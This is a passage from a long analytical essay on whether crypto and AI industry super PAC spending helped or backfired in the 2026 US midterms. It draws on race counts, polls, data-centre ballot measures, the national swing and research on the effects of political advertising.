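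White prefers instead to measure the losses by money spent. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent backed losers. White's chart shows a similar share for all crypto super PACs, which spent about $87 million of $170 million on campaigns that failed. This measure better reflects how the industry's most important efforts turned out, because it gives more weight to the races where the industry spent more. But Ohio dominates the result, and in the industry's other races only about 22% of the money was on the losing side.

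White's counts of competitive races avoid that problem, but they are small. Fairshake won ten of the 18 races, when coin tosses would have given it nine on average. It won one of the four general elections, which is not surprising either, since four coin tosses give no more than one head about 31% of the time. Those four races were also not really independent, because Democrats were gaining across the country, so the result is even weaker evidence about Fairshake. The network won nine of the other 14 races, all primaries, which is a respectable record but could also be luck.

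Sorting races by how close they were also has a timing problem. White used Cook's ratings from 20 October for the Senate and 23 October for the House, after the super PACs had done much of their spending. If early advertising turned a close race into a comfortable one, White's method would treat the candidate as a favourite who never needed the help. Fairshake could therefore argue that its spending produced some of its 74 easy wins. That argument is fair in principle but not very convincing for a House incumbent in a solid seat who received $150,000.

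Fairshake has a better argument for counting every race equally. The industry needs a majority in Congress, and a vote from a safe seat counts as much as one from a close seat. Spending on a loyal member in a safe district may also keep that member loyal for years. On this view, the high win rate shows that the network has many friends in the new Congress, and that it missed out on only three more through its defeats in Ohio, Michigan and Wisconsin.

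This is reasonable, but it implies that White's main point is correct. The members in safe seats would have returned to Congress anyway, so the 74 wins do not show that Fairshake can change who gets elected. A senator thinking of opposing the industry in 2028 will probably care less about those wins than about whether $55 million was enough to defeat Brown.

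## The In These Times explanation: did voters reject technology money?

In *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published in In These Times on 16 November 2026, Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro offered an explanation for why the industries' candidates lost. They argued that voters of both parties were worried about rising power bills, losing jobs to AI and technology companies' surveillance work for immigration agents. They said these voters turned against candidates with ties to the industry, and that refusing its money helped some candidates win.

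The article is an opinion piece by Llerena and Oshiro, who write as organisers with Make the Road Action. The group knocked on hundreds of thousands of doors and worked in places such as Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, Lansing in Michigan and Reno in Nevada. It heard from many voters directly, but Llerena and Oshiro say it had organised in some of the communities most hostile to technology companies. They also wanted the new Congress to hold hearings for AI executives, strengthen regulation and tax AI companies.

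The In These Times article gets some details wrong. It says Joe Lonsdale and Greg Brockman run Leading the Future, but they are donors to the network, not its leaders. It also calls Brockman the chief executive of OpenAI, when he is its president. The article states as fact that the network pulled back for fear of hurting its candidates, though the evidence for that motive is weak. These mistakes don't affect the main argument.

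A bigger difficulty is that the article combines three claims: that voters dislike data centres, that they punish candidates for ties to the industry, and that the industry's spending itself cost its candidates votes. Only the third would justify the word "backfired". A voter can hate a data centre planned nearby and still vote for a senator who supports it, and a senator can lose votes for supporting data centres without losing any because of a super PAC's advertisements.

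### The Pennsylvania canvass

Make the Road Action surveyed voters in north-eastern Pennsylvania, and more than 77% said they were worried about the growth of data centres, especially the effect on their electricity bills. The article focuses on working-class Latino voters in Reading and Hazleton, which it calls former Trump strongholds. It does not report how many people answered, how the canvassers chose them or how they worded the question. The findings date from about the end of July, three months before the vote.

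A canvass like this can easily exaggerate agreement, because people who stay at the door to talk to an organiser may already be sympathetic and some will agree out of politeness. Still, the result is believable, because a conventional poll found something similar. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poll* (2026) reported on a Quinnipiac University survey of 895 registered voters in the state, most of whom opposed AI data centres. In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 74% opposed one in their own community.

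That opposition might not decide many votes, judging by a Quinnipiac poll on Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor. In the poll, published in July, 56% of voters approved of Shapiro overall, but only 24% approved of his handling of data-centre development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At least 32% of voters therefore approved of Shapiro without approving of his handling of data centres.

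Shapiro evidently thought the issue was dangerous anyway. Some people who had voted for the governor in 2022 were considering staying home or writing in another name. He had once led a push to speed up permits, but in August he signed an order requiring developers to get local approval before the state reviews their applications (Spotlight PA, 2026). He won again in November, but the policy had changed by then, so the result can't show how many votes he would have lost under the old one.

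### Forty of 41 ballot measures

Local ballot measures on election day provide much better evidence that voters dislike data centres. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections, found that voters favoured limiting them in 40 of 41 measures (cited in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026). The measures were in ten states, but Ohio had 21 of them and Illinois seven (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026).

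In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counts slightly more measures and reports that the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of 47. The count comes from Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which probably has more measures because it combined Ballotpedia's list with information from county election offices and local news. The votes covered quite different questions.

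| What voters decided | Measures | Average share for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A moratorium or pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General planning or approval rules | 5 | 51% |
| A condition on tax breaks (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |

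Restrictions won by much wider margins when a measure was plainly about data centres than when it concerned general planning or approval rules. The side favouring restrictions averaged 76% of the vote where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it did not. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings covering some 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

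Some measures were only loosely about data centres. One in Janesville, Wisconsin, requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million on part of one site, where the city council had been considering an $8 billion data-centre campus (Ballotpedia, 2026). Ballotpedia's list also includes a measure in Emporia, Kansas, to ban certain battery storage systems. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected extra reviews for large industrial projects in general.

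These communities were not typical of the country. Many held votes because residents had already organised against a project or feared that one was coming, and all 47 measures together drew only about 260,000 votes. But exit polls and other election-day surveys show that opposition was much more widespread. Lundry reports that 76% of voters in both the NBC and CBS exit polls opposed a data centre in their community. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about three-quarters were also opposed in the Associated Press (AP) survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states.

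Most voters almost certainly did not want a data centre near them, but they were less hostile to data centres elsewhere. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 65% opposed one in their own town and 52% opposed them in the state, but opinion on data centres across the country was split evenly, 40% to 40%. A member of Congress who supports the AI industry nationally is a less immediate concern to voters than a data centre planned beside their house, so the landslides in local votes probably overstate the electoral danger to that member.

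### How much the issue affected votes for Congress

Llerena and Oshiro write that 56% of voters polled by the Wall Street Journal called data centres a key issue in choosing whom to support for Congress. The Journal was probably reporting NBC's exit poll, which gives the same total. In that poll, 23% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote and another 33% considered them a major one.

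Voters in the NBC poll could rate more than one issue as a crucial or major factor, and most did. Government corruption was rated that way by 90%, the cost of living by 89%, the war in Iran by 74% and immigration enforcement by 73%. AI and data centres came well behind at 56%. Because the question covered both, that figure includes anyone who was thinking mainly of jobs or AI safety rather than data centres.

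Other ways of asking produced much smaller numbers. About a quarter of voters in the AP survey called AI data centres crucial. Shortly before the election, the polling company TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters nationally, and only 3% named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, which put the issue 14th out of 15. OpenAI paid for that survey and had an obvious interest in the issue looking unimportant. But NBC also found 3% in its October poll, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

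TrueDot also ran an experiment, which Lundry describes, on how the wording of a question affects the answer. It divided its respondents at random into two halves:

- It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some".
- It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the "how much" question only to people who said yes. In that half, just 33% reported an influence.

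Because respondents were divided at random, the wording very likely caused the 24-point gap, whoever paid for the survey. The true figure may not be 33%, because some people may say no to the first question to get through the survey faster. But the experiment is a good reason not to read NBC's 56% as the share of voters whose choice depended on data centres. Even people who sincerely report an influence may already have been planning to vote for the same party.

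CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats. But three-quarters of all voters were opposed, so almost any party that won comfortably would have won most opponents too. Among Republicans, 62% opposed a data centre in their area, yet Republicans voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates. Voters in both parties opposed data centres, but this did not produce the break in party loyalty that the In These Times article describes.

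Several advocates and researchers nevertheless think the issue helped Democrats. A Hart Research exit poll commissioned by Climate Power, an advocacy group, found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). But voters in NBC's exit poll preferred Democrats on nearly every subject, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026), so the lead on data centres may simply reflect a general preference for Democrats.

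Four survey researchers argue more cautiously in Talking Points Memo that Republicans' links to an unpopular AI industry may have contributed to their losses. Their August survey of 1,000 adults found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. The survey measured how widespread this opposition was, but not how many people changed their votes because of it.

Polls that ask directly about candidates suggest that supporting data centres was a disadvantage, though not a huge one. In Pennsylvania, Emerson College Polling found that 31% of respondents would be less likely to back a candidate who supported building them, 22% would be more likely, and 47% said it would make no difference. Some of the 31% would never have voted for that candidate anyway.

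Campaign professionals disagreed about how well attacks on data centres worked. According to Lundry, an August memo from the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns reportedly called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in Ohio. Sherrod Brown's advertisements called Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and Brown won by about five points. Strategists from both parties told the New York Post just before the vote that the attacks were performing poorly.

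Reason also cites an analysis, posted on X, which found that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. The magazine still thinks the issue hurt Republicans, and suggests that Democrats struggled to stand out once candidates of both parties had turned against data centres. Democrats may also have used these advertisements more in difficult seats, where they would have done worse anyway.

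Primaries are a better test in one respect, because party loyalty can't explain a win over candidates of the same party. Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* reported that opponents of data centres won races for Congress and the state legislature in Michigan's August primaries. Those winners may have had other advantages. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But these were general elections in a year when Democrats won many other races.

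The polls and primaries make it likely that supporting data centres cost some candidates votes, but they don't show that voters cared whether those candidates had taken technology companies' money. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said a feeling that politicians weren't listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves. Some of those 28% may have been angry about donations, but they could equally have been angry at a council that approved a project over its residents' objections.

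### The members of Congress who lost

In These Times gives four examples from the House: Republicans Ryan Mackenzie and Rob Bresnahan in Pennsylvania, Republican Tom Barrett in Michigan's 7th District, and Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California's 34th.

The article attributes the two Pennsylvania defeats partly to the members' support for data centres and AI, and adds that both had taken large sums from technology executives. The issue featured in Bresnahan's race, where the Democrat Paige Cognetti campaigned against developers' secrecy, tax breaks and rising power bills. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July that Cognetti told technology companies to pay their own way, protect the water and hire local union workers, or "get out". Voters there had practical reasons to care, because data-centre complexes and new power lines were planned for the area.

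Barrett's opponent, Will Lawrence, ran on holding AI companies accountable, while Barrett had voted to stop states from regulating AI. Llerena and Oshiro say voters they met were deeply sceptical of Barrett. They were working in Lansing, so they may well have seen something national polls missed. But they do not report how many voters held this view or how many of those had supported Barrett in 2024.

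All three Republicans were vulnerable before data centres became a major issue. They had first won their seats in 2024, each by less than four percentage points, so a modest national swing would have been enough to unseat them. Their defeats support the article's argument only if they did worse than Republicans in similar districts who opposed data centres or had no money from the industry, and the article doesn't make that comparison.

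These races also aren't good evidence about super PACs. White's post-election list of competitive races with crypto or AI super PAC money includes none of the three, so the two industries' super PACs probably stayed out. The article refers to money from executives, who can give only a few thousand dollars directly to a candidate's campaign. Even if voters punished Mackenzie, Bresnahan and Barrett for their views on AI, that would not show whether tens of millions of dollars in advertising had backfired elsewhere.

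Gomez's defeat is more useful evidence, because a swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain why a Democrat lost to a progressive challenger in Los Angeles. The article presents it as the defeat of a Democrat who had become too friendly with technology companies.

But it also quotes a description of the contest as an "AI proxy battle", which suggests that rival AI interests favoured different candidates. If so, some of the industry's money may have helped the winner, as it helped Alex Bores in New York. Voters could also have preferred a progressive for reasons unrelated to AI. The race shows at most that support from part of the technology industry was not enough to save Gomez.

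### The Palantir claim

Palantir, a data company, had already become an issue in Bores's primary because of its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. By Llerena and Oshiro's analysis, about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost, as did six of the eight who received the most from its executives. They name Senator Susan Collins of Maine, who lost, as the largest recipient in Congress. By law, these donations must have come from people at Palantir or its PAC, not the company itself.

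Donors often give to incumbents who are in danger of losing, because those members need the money most. A donor may therefore see half of its incumbents lose, even though sitting members of Congress usually win. An invented example shows how this pattern of giving could produce the article's result even if voters didn't care about Palantir at all.

| Invented figures | Took Palantir money | Took none |
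|---|---|---|
| Republican incumbents in close races | 20 of 30 lost (67%) | 20 of 30 lost (67%) |
| Other incumbents | 0 of 10 lost | 0 of 330 lost |
| All incumbents | 20 of 40 lost (50%) | 20 of 360 lost (6%) |

In the bottom row, incumbents who took the money lose nine times as often as those who didn't. But in close races, two-thirds of the Republicans lose whether or not they took the money. The overall gap appears only because three-quarters of the recipients were in close races, compared with one in twelve of the other incumbents.

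The article gives only the real equivalent of the 50% figure. To test its claim, Llerena and Oshiro would need to compare recipients with incumbents of the same party, in equally close races, who took nothing from Palantir. If only ten of the 30 in the right-hand column had lost, there would be much more reason to suspect that the money hurt recipients. Even then, the recipients might have differed in other ways. For example, they might have been better known for supporting Trump's immigration policy.

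The figure for the top eight recipients has the same problem, and the sample is very small. Six of the eight lost, or 75%, compared with 12 of the 13 Republicans, or 92%, in the competitive races with crypto and AI money discussed earlier. If most of the eight were Republicans in similar trouble, six losses would be unsurprising. Collins had served for decades in a state that often votes for Democrats, and would have attracted plenty of donors in a difficult year even without Palantir.

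### South Carolina and "Data Center Darline"

South Carolina's Senate race is the best place to look for a backlash against the spending itself. The race drew the largest general-election campaign by any AI super PAC, the candidates disagreed openly about data centres, and the Democrat attacked the super PAC by describing its donors. WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews' victory in South Carolina* (2026) reported that the candidates' positions felt personal to some voters.

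Darline Graham, the Republican, had entered the Senate by appointment after her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died in office. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, is a paediatrician. The Associated Press called the race for Andrews on election night, according to *Democrat Annie Andrews notches upset win in South Carolina Senate race* (Broderick, 2026). *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina as Darline Graham falls* (Raw Story, 2026) reported that Andrews led by about 51% to 47% with 86% of the expected vote counted.

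The campaign website *Data Center Darline* (2026) made the attack in three parts. It first quoted Graham, including the line "I just said I'm for data centers." It then accused the senator of supporting nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centres, which it said would raise electricity and water bills. Finally, it told readers to follow the money, saying that a pro-AI super PAC had spent more than $1.1 million on Graham and naming Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz among the donors.

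Data centres were also a local issue. The site described a nearly $3 billion data-centre project in Spartanburg, where residents had gone to court because they felt the public had not had a proper chance to review it. Republicans in the state were also uneasy. In May, Representative Nancy Mace had called for a one-year halt to new data-centre construction in South Carolina, arguing that families should not have to pay for technology companies' power, according to her office's *Rep. Nancy Mace Calls For One-Year Moratorium On New Data Centers* (2026). By supporting data centres so plainly, Graham therefore risked losing some Republicans as well as independents.

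Leading the Future kept spending in support of Graham after Andrews began using the network's donors as a line of attack. The website still put the total at $1.1 million in late September, but by the end of the campaign it had reached $4.8 million according to Stan, or $4.1 million according to White. Roughly three-quarters of the money therefore arrived after the attack had begun. The network may have judged that the advertisements would do more good than harm, or that Graham was already in enough trouble to justify the risk.

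Graham had other problems. Easley (2026), in *Annie Andrews Shows Why South Carolina May Turn Blue*, wrote that Graham complained about having to campaign, seemed unqualified and appeared to owe the seat to family connections. The piece comes from a strongly anti-Trump newsletter, so its judgement of a Republican is not neutral. But it was published three days before the vote, so it can't have been invented to explain the result. It also mentions Republican anger at having to spend money in a state the party normally wins easily.

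Other Republican senators lost in conservative states with much less help from the AI industry. Roger Marshall lost in Kansas, where an AI super PAC spent $81,000. Dan Sullivan lost in Alaska, where none of the crypto and AI super PACs that White tracks spent anything. So a Republican could lose such a seat in 2026 without a large AI campaign for opponents to attack, though AI spending may still have hurt Graham.

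Graham lost by about four points, so the race would have been about even if two in every hundred voters had chosen him instead of Andrews. Given how unpopular data centres were, Graham's support for them quite possibly moved that many people. But Andrews could have used Graham's recorded comments and support for tax breaks even if Leading the Future had never spent a dollar. The super PAC's spending also let Andrews suggest that Graham's position had been bought.

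The super PAC's advertisements presumably won Graham some votes too. The spending backfired only if Andrews's attacks on the donors lost Graham more votes than the advertisements won him. Neither In These Times nor Stan cites a poll that measured either effect, and the result would look the same if the $4.8 million had slightly helped a candidate who was losing for other reasons.

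## The national swing to the Democrats and the limits of political advertising

Party affiliation may explain Graham's defeat, and most of the industries' other losses, more simply than anger about technology does. Crypto and AI super PACs mostly supported Republicans in close general-election races, and Republicans lost almost everywhere. If belonging to the president's party was enough to defeat these candidates, the industries' money may have done little to help or hurt them.

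### The size of the swing

Democrats held 214 House seats before the vote, according to Stanton (2026), in *Map Shows Closest House Races as Cook Shifts 19 Seats Toward Democrats*. By 22 November they had won at least 258, their largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They also gained Senate seats in Maine, Ohio, Iowa, Kansas, North Carolina, South Carolina and Texas, going from 47 seats to 54. No Democrat had won a Senate race in Kansas since 1932, according to Stanton and Bickerton (2026), in *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*. A later count in a personal newsletter, No One Asked But...Politics' *No One Asked, But… The Votes Are In* (2026), adds Alaska and Mississippi to the gains, for a total of 56 seats.

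Democratic candidates led the national House vote by 14.1 percentage points in a Cook Political Report count cited in Political Wire's *A Landslide by Any Measure* (2026). Counts from earlier in November showed slightly smaller leads because western states were still counting. One of them put Democrats at 56.1%, their highest share in a midterm since 1974, and Republicans at 42.4%, according to King's *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate* (2026).

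The polling analyst G. Elliott Morris projected a swing of 15.5 points against Trump's party since 2024. This is the change in the gap between the parties, equivalent to about eight in every hundred voters switching sides, though some of it must have come from changes in who voted. The only larger midterm swing against a president's party since 1946 was 17.8 points in 2010 (Morris, *Trump wasn't on the ballot, but Trumpism was*, 2026).

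The president's party nearly always loses ground in midterms. Morris attributes about 5 points of the 15.5-point swing to Trump's unusual unpopularity and leaves about 3.4 unexplained, which implies that an ordinary midterm backlash accounts for the remaining 7 or so. These estimates are rough because they are based on patterns in past elections. The unexplained part might reflect some anger about AI or data centres, along with turnout, prices and the appeal of particular candidates. Some of that anger could also have contributed to Trump's unpopularity, since he was close to the technology and crypto industries.

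Voters mostly talked about other issues. PBS News reported that about four in ten voters in the AP survey named the economy as the country's most important issue, and three in ten named the state of democracy. About two-thirds said Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and eight in ten of those voters chose the Democrat for the House, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). They blamed tariffs and the war with Iran for rising prices. CBS News (2026) also concluded from its exit poll that economic issues had hurt the president's party.

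Republican leaders somewhat reluctantly gave similar explanations. Trump acknowledged that the war had played a part but said, "The election wasn't my election," as King reported. Trump also suggested that Republican voters disliked some of his endorsed candidates for not being fully loyal to him. Vice President JD Vance repudiated the war the day after the vote.

The swing was also visible long before the industries' autumn campaigns. Trump carried Georgia's 14th congressional district by almost 37 points in 2024, but the Republican candidate won a special election there in April 2026 by only 12. *'In rural, urban, red, blue, Democrats have overperformed everywhere'* (Bauer, Amy and Cooper, 2026) describes similar movement in Wisconsin, Texas and Florida. Special elections attract few voters and can mislead, but these results all showed a shift towards the Democrats, and they came before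 Fairshake's Ohio advertisements and most of Leading the Future's spending on Graham.

### Separating the money from the party

In the 13 competitive races listed earlier, crypto and AI groups backed the Republican in 11, the Democrat in one and both sides in the other. Ten of those 11 Republicans lost. Industry support and the Republican label coincided so often that their effects can't be separated using these results, a problem called confounding. A voter punishing Trump and a voter punishing the technology industry would usually have voted for the same Democrat.

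Counting more wins and losses would do little to show whether industry money helped or hurt candidates. Democrats won every House race that three leading forecasters had rated a toss-up in mid-September, according to Morris. Republicans in those races lost whether or not they had industry money, so the money could have helped or hurt them by two points without changing a single result.

A better test would use vote margins. For each race with industry money, an analyst would measure how far the margin had moved towards the Democrats since 2024, and then do the same for similar races without the money:

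*Effect of the money = movement in funded races − movement in similar unfunded races*

If the margin moved 17 points in the funded races and 15 in the others, the money would appear to have reduced its candidates' margins by two points. Nobody seems to have published this kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences, for the crypto and AI super PACs.

A rough version is possible for a few Senate races. The table uses the 2024 presidential vote as the starting point because every state has one.

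| Race | Crypto and AI super PAC money | Trump's lead in 2024 | Democratic lead in 2026 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $64 million | 11.2 points | About 5 | About 16 |
| South Carolina | $4.1 million to $4.8 million | 17.9 | About 4 | About 22 |
| Michigan | $1.9 million | 1.4 | 6.4, with 92% counted | About 8 |
| Texas | $1.4 million | 14 | About 10 | About 24 |
| Kansas | $81,000 | 16 | Democrat won | More than 16 |
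| Alaska | None | 13 | Democrat won | More than 13 |
| National House vote | – | 1.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

The table gives no evidence that more industry money went with a bigger loss. Ohio had by far the most industry money, but its margin moved almost exactly as far as the country's did. Texas moved most, with much less crypto money than Ohio and none listed from AI groups, but Musk also spent there, so it is a poor example of a race without technology money. Kansas and Alaska had almost no industry money, and their margins moved by at least 16 points and at least 13 points respectively.

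The swing seems to depend more on how Republican a state already was. Michigan, which Trump barely won, moved 8 points, while Texas and South Carolina, where Republicans had more voters to lose, moved more than 20. A proper comparison would therefore have to match Ohio with states that voted for Trump by similar margins.

Whether the crypto money looks useless or quite effective also depends on the starting point used for comparison. Brown lost the 2024 Senate race by 3.6 points, running 7.6 points better than the Democratic presidential candidate in Ohio. If he had kept that personal advantage and gained the full national swing, he would have won by about 12 points. He won by about five, so on this measure Husted did seven points better than expected. That might mean that the crypto advertisements worked, or equally that Brown had fewer voters left to gain because he had already won over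 many of the kind of Republican-leaning voters who deserted the party elsewhere in 2026.

Even a careful study would struggle to detect a small effect because margins shifted by very different amounts from state to state. If other races varied as much as the four in the table with known margins, an analyst would need about 800 races with industry money and 800 without it to have a good chance of detecting a one-point effect, but only about 470 seats in Congress were up for election. Detecting a five-point effect would still take around 30 races of each kind, far more than the number of close general elections in which these groups spent heavily. Adjusting for each district's voting history would help, but probably not enough.

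The groups also tended to spend on candidates who were already in trouble. In October the Cook Political Report found Republicans struggling especially in Ohio, Nebraska and Kansas, where voters were frustrated about the economy, according to Political Wire's *Eleven More House Races Shift Toward Democrats* (2026). Crypto's two largest general-election campaigns were in Ohio and Nebraska. As with the Palantir donations, a simple comparison would make the spending look like the cause of the trouble that had prompted it.

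### What the primaries add

Candidates in a primary usually share a party, so if voters were rejecting technology money itself, the candidates the industries backed should have done badly in primaries, especially Democratic ones. The results were mixed. The industries lost heavily in Illinois, but most of crypto's money in competitive primaries went to the winning side.

The primaries are better evidence than the November elections of whether voters were reacting against technology spending, even though they happened before public opinion on AI had fully hardened. White, who had been unsure what to make of the Illinois losses, thinks instead that "November brought a clearer answer," but party and industry support nearly coincided in November, which makes their effects hard to separate. They did not coincide in the primaries, and the primary results don't show a general backlash against the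 spending.

Lang and Price report that several progressive candidates in Democratic primaries successfully attacked opponents over their ties to crypto. These candidates presumably used the attack where they expected it to work, so their success may not carry over to a general election, where many voters would have to abandon their party to act on the criticism.

Fairshake's own general-election spending is also weak evidence against the idea that crypto's support by itself hurt candidates. Of the six House candidates on whom it spent $1 million or more, three had won by the day after the vote. These were probably Janelle Bynum, Steven Horsford and Derek Tran, the Democrats it supported most heavily. Steil and Huizenga, both Republicans, lost. Fairshake spent broadly similar sums on these candidates, but the results followed party lines. The evidence is weak because the Democrats were in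 safer seats.

### Why the money leaned Republican

Much of the Republican lean came from a policy of defending allies already in office. The Cook Political Report found in September that almost all of the most competitive House races in 2026 were in districts Trump had won, as quoted in Political Wire's *Republicans On Track to Lose House Majority* (2026). In the Senate, Michigan was the only Democratic-held seat that still looked competitive by election day. A network protecting incumbents in close races would therefore have supported mostly Republicans even if it had no preference between the parties.

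The crypto industry also had particular reasons to want these Republicans re-elected. Steil chaired the House subcommittee responsible for digital assets, Grigera Naón notes, and no Democratic senator had voted for the CLARITY Act. Supporting Steil might persuade other members that the industry supports its allies even when they lose, which would help when it needs more favours later.

The industry should have known that the House was likely to change hands. The same Cook report said Republicans were on course to lose their majority despite "a massive reserve of cash". In late October, Cook moved 19 more House races towards the Democrats and none towards the Republicans, according to Stanton. But forecasters underestimated the swing. Morris calculates that they have typically missed about half of a House wave since 1998, and that they missed by more than usual in 2026. A strategist could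 reasonably have overestimated the chances of Steil, Huizenga and Husted.

The roughly $3.6 million that Fairshake spent on Steil and Huizenga looks like a reasonable price for loyalty. The spending in Ohio is harder to defend, because it was already clear which party would probably win the House when the industry began attacking a Democrat it might soon have to work with. Larger campaigns for friendly Democrats, like those of 2024, would not have saved Husted, but they might have given the industry more allies in the party that was about to take control.

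### What research says advertising can do

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacted some voters but not a randomly chosen control group, and researchers compared how the two groups planned to vote. On average, contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact months before the vote sometimes persuaded people, but the effect faded by election day.

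This evidence is an imperfect guide to super PACs, because most of the experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and mail, and few tested television. Kalla and Broockman also found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. Most people in a general election already know which party they prefer, but the party label does not help them choose between candidates in a primary, so an advertisement may be much of what they know about a candidate.

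Television advertising is harder to study because campaigns advertise most where they expect a close race. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), by Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti, addresses this problem by comparing neighbouring counties in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. American television markets follow county boundaries, so two neighbouring counties can receive very different numbers of political advertisements simply because they belong to different markets.

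They found that advertising hardly changed total turnout but did affect the result. When one side's advertising advantage grew by one standard deviation (roughly how much that advantage typically varied between counties), its lead in the vote grew by about 0.5 percentage points. The advertisements seemed to work mainly by changing which party's supporters voted.

Presidential candidates are unusually well known, so findings from presidential races may understate what advertising can do for a Senate candidate. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied races from president down to state treasurer between 2000 and 2018. They compared neighbouring counties across television market borders and followed the same counties from one election to the next. Advertising had much larger effects in lower-level races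 than in presidential ones. Unlike Spenkuch and Toniatti, they concluded that it worked mostly by changing people's choice of candidate, not by bringing supporters to the polls.

Husted lost by about five points. At the rate Spenkuch and Toniatti estimated, closing that gap would have taken an implausible extra advertising advantage of about ten standard deviations. The effect in a Senate race is probably several times larger, but even then the Republicans would have needed to advertise far more than Brown's side, which was also advertising heavily. The same reasoning applies to 2024, when Brown lost by 3.6 points. Crypto money may have contributed to that defeat, but it is unlikely to have accounted for the whole margin, despite Fairshake's later claims.

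In early 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign to choose at random where and when some of its first advertisements would run. Their study, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), found that the advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but that the effect mostly disappeared within about a week. Money spent on advertisements in September may therefore do little for a candidate in November unless the campaign keeps advertising.

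Newer experiments have mostly found small effects too:

- Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people during and after the 2016 presidential primaries. Watching a single advertisement moved people's choice of candidate by an average of 0.7 percentage points.
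- Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Trump in 2020. It had no detectable effect on overall turnout, though it may have raised turnout slightly among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it among those who leaned towards Trump.
- Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, removed political advertisements from the feeds of thousands of randomly chosen users for six weeks. They found no detectable change in turnout or in how much people liked the candidates.

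Some advertisements work better than others. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) examined 617 advertisements that campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Common theories about what makes a message persuasive did not predict well which advertisements would work. Groups with enough money to test many versions and broadcast the best one widely, such as Fairshake, can gain an edge, but that edge is small compared with a 15-point national swing.

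None of these studies covers the 2026 elections, and an average can hide unusual cases. Still, the studies make it unlikely that technology money could have rescued many of these Republicans. They also give reason to doubt that the advertisements did great harm.

### Crowded races

Most campaigns gain less from each extra dollar as the amount of advertising in a race increases. The first few million dollars may introduce a candidate to people who have never heard of them, while later advertisements repeatedly reach many of the same people.

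Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of one side's advertising gains it the same number of votes. Adding $64 million to a $20 million campaign would more than quadruple its spending, which is just over two doublings. Adding $64 million to a $200 million campaign would raise its spending by only about a third, or 0.4 of a doubling. The added money would gain about five times as many votes in the first race as in the second. Ohio, where independent spending alone passed $350 million, was much more like the second.

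Super PACs also get less airtime for their money than candidates do. In the last 60 days before a general election, federal law entitles candidates to a television station's lowest rate, while outside groups pay the market price, which rises when many groups compete for the same slots. A dollar donated to Husted's campaign would have bought more advertising than a dollar spent by Defend American Jobs, but contribution limits meant that the industry could give directly only a tiny part of what it wanted to spend.

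In the television studies, the effect of advertising depends mostly on how much more one side advertises than the other, so an opponent who matches the spending can cancel most of its effect. Large outside spending can even help the opponent raise that money, because a candidate attacked by crypto billionaires can cite the attacks when asking small donors for help. No published figure shows how much this raised for Brown, but any such donations would have reduced Fairshake's advantage.

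On this reasoning, the industry's money was most likely to work in Nebraska and the primaries. Fairshake was the largest spender in Nebraska's Senate race, in a small state with cheaper airtime than Ohio, and it opposed an independent who had no party label to rely on. Many House primaries had little other advertising. Crypto got its better results in these races, as one would expect from the research, but it had also picked some candidates who were likely to win anyway.

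### Failing and backfiring

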